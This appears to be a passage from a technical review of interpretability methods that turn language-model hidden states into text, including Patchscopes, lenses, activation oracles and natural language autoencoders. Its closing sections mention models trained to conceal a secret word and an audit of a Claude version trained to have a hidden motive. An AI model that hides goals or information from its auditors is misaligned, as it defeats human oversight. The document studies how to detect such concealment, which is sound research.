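To go beyond examples, the researchers took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about entities, and compared the generated descriptions with those on Wikipedia. Their main score, RougeL, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "American actor and rapper", the output "American actor" gets 0.67 on the usual version of the score, because all of its words and half of the reference's match. "American politician" gets 0.33 even though it describes the wrong person. The score is therefore better for following a trend than for counting correct identifications.

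The scores rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell. Popular subjects scored much higher than rare ones, and two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. The experiment shows that Patchscopes can produce sensible descriptions from early layers, where projection gives no clear pattern. But it includes no logit lens, tuned lens or probe, so it doesn't measure how much better Patchscopes is than those methods.

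The fall after layer 5 may come more from the method than from the hidden states. When Vicuna's state for "Paris Hilton" comes from layer 5 or 6, the model describes a socialite and television personality. With the state from layer 7 it writes "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and with the state from layer 10 "x is a placeholder". This is placeholder contamination, the effect of the "x" that remains in the layers below the patch. A later target layer leaves the "x" in more layers.

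Because the source and target layers move together in this experiment, the fall could come from either. Keeping the target layer early while varying the source layer would separate the two effects. The heatmaps from the attribute experiment, which varied both, show lower success with late target layers. Contamination appears only at layer 10 in the "James Bond" example and not at all in the six Pythia examples. It cannot affect the first token after the patch, so it does not affect the next-token results. Caciularu, Ghandeharioun and their co-authors left it to future work to measure how common contamination is and whether another placeholder would reduce it.

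Barez and colleagues note that decoding models are not trained to read patched states, and that a patch can produce activations unlike those the model encountered in training. This is a more general cause of bad output, so a nonsensical description is weak evidence that the information is missing from the state.

### Using a larger model as the decoder

To test whether a more capable model could describe hidden states better, the researchers patched states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, using learned affine maps between the two. The 13B model's descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model's descriptions of its own states, for both popular and rare subjects.

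The gain was not repeated in Pythia, where switching to the larger model helped less because the 6.9B model already produced better descriptions than the 12B model. The Patchscopes paper speculates that the larger model may be geared more towards producing output than interpreting its input. Two model families with different results are not enough to establish that a bigger decoder helps, and the larger Vicuna may score higher partly because it stores more information about the subjects.

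In the next-token version of the experiment, at the best combinations of layers, the larger model recovered the smaller model's top token in about 70% of cases for the Vicuna family and 80% for the Pythia family. Patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best. A simple map can therefore transfer useful information between related models.

### A later check against the logit lens

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an answer while it writes out its reasoning. They mainly used the logit lens, and counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. As a check, they applied Patchscopes to 8,864 reasoning steps from three models on seven benchmarks. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layers.

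In 24.4% of steps at middle depth, Patchscopes found the correct answer but the logit lens did not. The reverse never happened. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative and misses commitments that Patchscopes detects.

The numbers can also be read less favourably. Suppose the logit lens had never found the answer at middle depth, while Patchscopes found it in 24.4% of steps. Agreement would still be 75.6%, but only because both methods failed on those steps, and it would be no better than chance. This is an extreme case, but the study's layer analysis found that the answer's probability often rises sharply only near the end of the network. The share of steps on which both methods found the answer would be more informative than total agreement.

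Agreement also can't show that either method is right, because both start from the same hidden states and there is no independent record of which answer the model has reached. The extra 24.4% could be answers that the hidden state contains in a form projection can't read, or answers computed during the decoding run. The check therefore suggests that Patchscopes is more sensitive than the logit lens, but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

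### Other ways to repair projection

Free text is not the only possible remedy for projection's faults. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It keeps the single-token output and changes the map. A small change δ to the state at position t and layer ℓ changes the last-layer state at the same or a later position t′ by approximately Kδ, where

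K = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The researchers average K over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer. The lens is then

p = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The new method is another last-layer projection in the Patchscopes notation, with f(h) = J_ℓ h. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. The method therefore fits the paper's unification, but it is also an alternative to decoding into text, which the paper claims is the better remedy. Computing J_ℓ requires sample prompts but no labels.

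The invented model from the previous section, with "Paris" as (1, 0), "Rome" as (0, 1) and "the" as (−1, −1), shows what averaging does. Suppose a change in the first number always doubles by the last layer, while a change in the second is multiplied by 3 in half of all contexts and by −3 in the rest. The average matrix then doubles the first number and sets the second to zero. It turns h = (1, 2) into (2, 0), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.87, whereas the logit lens gave "Rome" 0.73.

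Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, put this in general terms. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v),

where a is the average size of the response, and ρ_τ and ρ_c, both between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the response is across token positions and across contexts. In the example, the second number has a = 3 but ρ_c = 0, so it vanishes. The lens favours content that has the same effect everywhere and can miss content whose effect depends on context. Ostrow and colleagues also warn that the average need not resemble the Jacobian of any particular prompt.

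The lens can still show more than the next token. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of the word. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps because it is trained to match the final output.

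The Jacobian lens does not solve the problem of the earliest layers either. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network and is coherent from about 38% to 92% of the depth. In a 40-layer model, that would be roughly layers 15 to 37, whereas Vicuna's descriptions of Diana became correct at layer 6. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. Gurnee and colleagues say the early noise could mean that the lens fails there or that there is little to find. When they mixed the input vectors of two country names, the hidden state shifted from a gradual blend to a clear choice at around 38% depth. They found this without using the lens, which suggests that the model itself changes at that depth.

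In its basic form, the lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so it could not produce the description of Diana. But a method can retrieve longer descriptions instead of generating them. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares a hidden state with stored states from about three million image captions and returns the captions whose states are most similar. Across 15 models, an AI judge rated 68% of the states computed for parts of an image as interpretable with this method, compared with 24% for the logit lens, which did especially badly in early layers. The judge saw only the matching word from each caption, so the 68% does not measure whether the full captions were accurate. The method needs no training and cannot make up a sentence, but it can return only captions in its collection. The paper's main comparison did not include Patchscopes.

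## Whether the text describes the hidden state or the decoding model's own knowledge

Suppose a Patchscope takes the hidden state at "States" from a passage about the United States and patches it into "The largest city in x", and the model writes "New York City". The same output could come from a hidden state that contained the city's name or from one that contained only enough to identify the country. In the second case, the layers above the patch could retrieve the city from the model's own knowledge of the United States, just as they would if the prompt had named the country.

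The attribute experiment cannot tell these cases apart, because it kept only facts that GPT-J could already supply from the subject's name.

The decoding model may add facts from its own weights to the text, and how much this matters depends on which model decodes. If the same model does both runs, the inspected model has at least learned those facts, and the only mistake is to think they were in the hidden state when they were in the weights of later layers. If the decoder is a different model, or a copy of the inspected model from before fine-tuning, the text may contain facts that the inspected model never learned. This is a particular problem for safety audits, which look for knowledge or intentions that a model does not reveal.

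Ghandeharioun et al. anticipated part of the objection by noting that the computation after the patch can add information. The patch guarantees only that nothing else from the source prompt reaches that computation. They therefore claim only that the later computation can decode the information from the state. This claim is defensible but weaker than their description of the method as "translating" what a state encodes.

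Probing has a similar problem, because a powerful probe trained on enough examples can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the state. This is one reason researchers keep probes linear. A language model is far more powerful than any linear probe and has learned the facts before the experiment starts. The Patchscopes paper counts the model's nonlinearity as an advantage over linear probes because it can capture more complex relations, but the nonlinearity also makes it harder to know what the state contributed.

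### Answering from the input text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (This is not the Li team that compared Patchscopes with the logit lens.) They asked whether verbalisers, the language models that put hidden states into words, provide privileged information, which they define as information one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

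Their first experiment took six attribute tasks from the collection of facts used in the Patchscopes paper. They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the training method introduced with LatentQA. LIT fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about hidden states and gives it the states of every input token at one layer. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question, but no hidden states.

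| Method | What the verbaliser receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | one hidden state | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | all hidden states from one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | the input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These average accuracies don't compare Patchscopes and the baseline on equal terms. The baseline receives the whole input, while Patchscopes works from one vector, but Patchscopes gets one attempt per target layer (32 in Llama) and the baseline gets only one. The 0.38 is also a rough figure, since it rose to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel on several GPUs. They take this as a sign that Patchscopes is inconsistent, though a fault in one of the two set-ups could also explain it.

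So the low score does not show that Patchscopes reports the decoder's knowledge. The baseline's high score is more important, because if a model can do this well without any hidden states, success on these tasks by any method is not evidence of privileged information.

Li and colleagues then tested whether hidden states preserve enough of the input to explain the verbalisers' scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from the states at layer 15, then gave Llama the rebuilt text and the question. When the separate model used all the states in the layer, it rebuilt the text almost word for word, and Llama's answers were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks.

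Text rebuilt from a single state preserved only the gist. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". With text from the better of the two rebuilding models, Llama still matched or beat Patchscopes on currencies, the origins of foods and the makers of products. It did much worse on athletes and stars, scoring 0.05 on constellations against 0.28 for Patchscopes. The rebuilt texts often replaced a name with a similar one, which would lead Llama to answer about the wrong athlete. Patchscopes probably identified the subject better on these tasks, but that does not mean it recovered anything else.

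### Invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite sport. They fine-tuned a model on 500 biographies and interviews per person, then ran it on "My name is" followed by a name. A verbaliser without this training decoded the resulting hidden states, using prompts such as "The country of origin for x".

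In the original version, the attributes suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. A shuffled version reassigns the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. A fantasy version invents the names and attributes, as with Gravos Brixuna from Veloria, who plays Zephyrball.

On the fantasy version, Patchscopes and LIT both scored 0 on all six attributes. The inspected model had learned the facts, since it scored 50% to 92% across the attributes when prompted directly. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalisers may be limited to their own knowledge of the world.

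But the zeros could have other causes. The verbaliser had never encountered "Zephyrball" and would have had to spell it out from a vector. The states may also have contained little to find, because a model can process "My name is Gravos Brixuna" without yet recalling his favourite sport. On an extended fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe averaged only about 25% accuracy, compared with at least 10% for guessing.

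The shuffled version is better evidence because its answers are ordinary words. The table compares how often the verbalisers gave the answers the inspected model had learned with how often they gave the original answers, which suit the names but which this model had not been taught.

| Attribute | Patchscopes, learned answer | Patchscopes, original answer | LIT, learned answer | LIT, original answer |
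|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Music genre | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

LIT's result is clearest for countries, where it almost always gave the country that the name suggests and almost never the one that the inspected model had learned. Patchscopes shows the same pattern less strongly. Its scores of 0.24 and 0.27 for learned sports and games are probably lucky guesses, because Llama scored 0.19 on both when Li and colleagues asked it 32 times without any hidden state. Li and colleagues liken the shuffling to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang devised for probes in 2019. The states may still have contained the name but not the learned facts. In that case, the verbalisers filled the gap with a stereotype,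 without any warning, rather than overlooking information in the states.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse. They taught the verbaliser facts about fantasy people and had it decode states from a model that had never learned them. A faithful verbaliser should score 0. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, depending on the attribute, and LIT between 0.12 and 0.45. The correct answers cannot have come from the inspected model, but the verbaliser may have guessed some of them rather than recalled facts about each person. With ten equally common answers to choose from, four different guesses would include the right one 40% of the time, and Patchscopes had 32 attempts. LIT had one, so its 0.45 for favourite food is harder to explain by chance.

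Results across model families were poor too. Li and colleagues passed Llama's states to Ministral, whereas the Patchscopes paper had tried only models of the same family. With a single source layer and target layer, Patchscopes scored at most 0.14, but it reached only 0.22 when Llama decoded its own states under the same restriction, so its accuracy could not have fallen far. LIT's accuracy fell from between 0.41 and 0.84 to between 0 and 0.20. For a passage about paella, the Llama verbaliser gave the Balearic Islands as the country of origin and the Ministral verbaliser gave Japan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate, and do not claim that decoding across families is impossible.

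Li and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer descriptions of names with the shuffled people. An ordinary verbaliser got no more than 3% right in any of the first ten layers, whether or not the inspected model had learned the facts. When both models had learned them, accuracy was between 19% and 35%. The results table does not include the case where only the verbaliser had learned the facts, which would show whether the inspected model's knowledge added anything.

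Descriptions such as those of Diana can still be informative with the right comparison. If the decoding model, target prompt and target layer are fixed, a change in the text from one source layer to the next must come from the state. Such a test could show at which layer the state begins to identify Diana, even if the decoder supplies her dates and her marriage. Li and colleagues propose a similar comparison between models. They suggest finding inputs to which two models respond differently, then checking whether the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives the other model's state. They still call verbalisation "potentially promising" and mainly ask for better controls.

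### Training the verbaliser

One response to these failures is to train the verbaliser to read patched states. LatentQA does this with conversations in which a system prompt tells the assistant how to behave, for instance like a pirate. The verbaliser receives hidden states from the conversation and learns to answer questions about the assistant's tone or instructions. The trainers know the right answers because they have the system prompt.

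Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the verbaliser predicts the words before or after the tokens whose states it receives. The second task needs no human labels. They also changed the patch. For a placeholder with state p and an inspected state v, the new state is

p + ‖p‖ · v/‖v‖,

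where ‖p‖ is the length of p. The inspected state is therefore rescaled to the placeholder's length and added, whereas a Patchscope would replace p.

Karvonen and colleagues use Patchscopes as their untrained baseline. They built a version of PersonaQA with 100 people and shuffled attributes. They trained their oracles only on hidden states from the original models, then tested them on states from copies fine-tuned on the invented facts. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set. It reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5, although adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model.

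A score of 14% is low, but it provides a kind of evidence the original attribute test could not, because the oracle had never learned these facts and the shuffling made stereotypes useless. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing would succeed about 3–5% of the time, which is roughly what the untrained model scored. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader would score. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their hidden states may not represent the facts reliably.

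Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. The word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training on that model, so neither copying the input nor recalling a known fact explains the result. The oracle could still have inferred the word from a hint represented in the hidden state.

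Training has not made the answers dependable. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a concept can be present in a state without the oracle mentioning it.

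Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination, vagueness and text inversion (answering from a reconstruction of the input) as the remaining problems. To discourage inversion, they split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from hidden states in the first. Another language model wrote the questions so that they could not be answered from the text of the first part. The oracles became more specific and hallucinated less, but they still hallucinated often.

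Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only answers that recur. On the secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6% without this filter. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree raised it to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed. The filter should work well against random errors, but it would not help much with an error like LIT's on the shuffled countries, because a verbaliser that associates Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan is likely to repeat the association.

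*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the source text from a hidden state and a separate model with fixed weights to answer questions about that text. Users can read the reconstructed text to see what the answer is based on. However, the method is designed to recover the input, not what the inspected model knows beyond it.

### Rebuilding the state from its description

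Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May, offer a way to score a description without knowing the right answer. Adam Pearce, one of the five Patchscopes authors, is also an author of this paper. One copy of the inspected model turns a hidden state h into text, and another copy turns the text back into a vector r. Training rewards both for making r close to h. With m as the average hidden state, the score is

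1 − E‖h − r‖² / E‖h − m‖²,

where E is an average over many states. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting m, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Copies without any preparation wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries written by Claude.

A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the state, but not that every statement in the text was in the state. In the United States example, if the verbaliser writes "the country whose largest city is New York City", the second copy can identify the country and rebuild the state well, even if the state never contained the city. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the state encodes.

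The descriptions also contain false statements about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

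A rhyming experiment gives better evidence that the text can reflect something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the text describing its hidden state mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

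Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to have a hidden motive. It reports that AI auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge related to the motive. By Li and colleagues' standard, the result does not show that the motive was in the hidden states. This may not matter to an auditor, since knowledge in the copied weights is also in the audited model. It matters more if the auditor wants to know whether the motive was active at a particular moment.

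Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question, because a question gives the verbaliser information it can use to construct a plausible answer. For example, Li and colleagues gave LIT states from a phrase about a New Zealand coin, with a prompt claiming that the currency must be the shekel, and LIT's answer agreed with the claim. A Patchscope prompt such as "The largest city in x" also supplies part of the answer, so the concern also applies to untrained decoding.

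Training an oracle takes less compute than the contrast with "training-free" methods suggests. Unlike a probe, an oracle needs only one round of training per model and can then take any question. Karvonen and colleagues trained one in 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and in 90 for a model with 70 billion. Autoencoders need more compute. The main stage of training for a 27-billion-parameter model took 576 GPU-hours, and each description requires about 500 tokens of output. For anyone looking for knowledge that the input does not reveal, training an oracle seems worthwhile, given how little untrained decoding recovered in the same tests. Patchscopes is still useful for a quick look at how a model has interpreted a name, because the user can check the description against the input and any details the decoder fills in do little harm.
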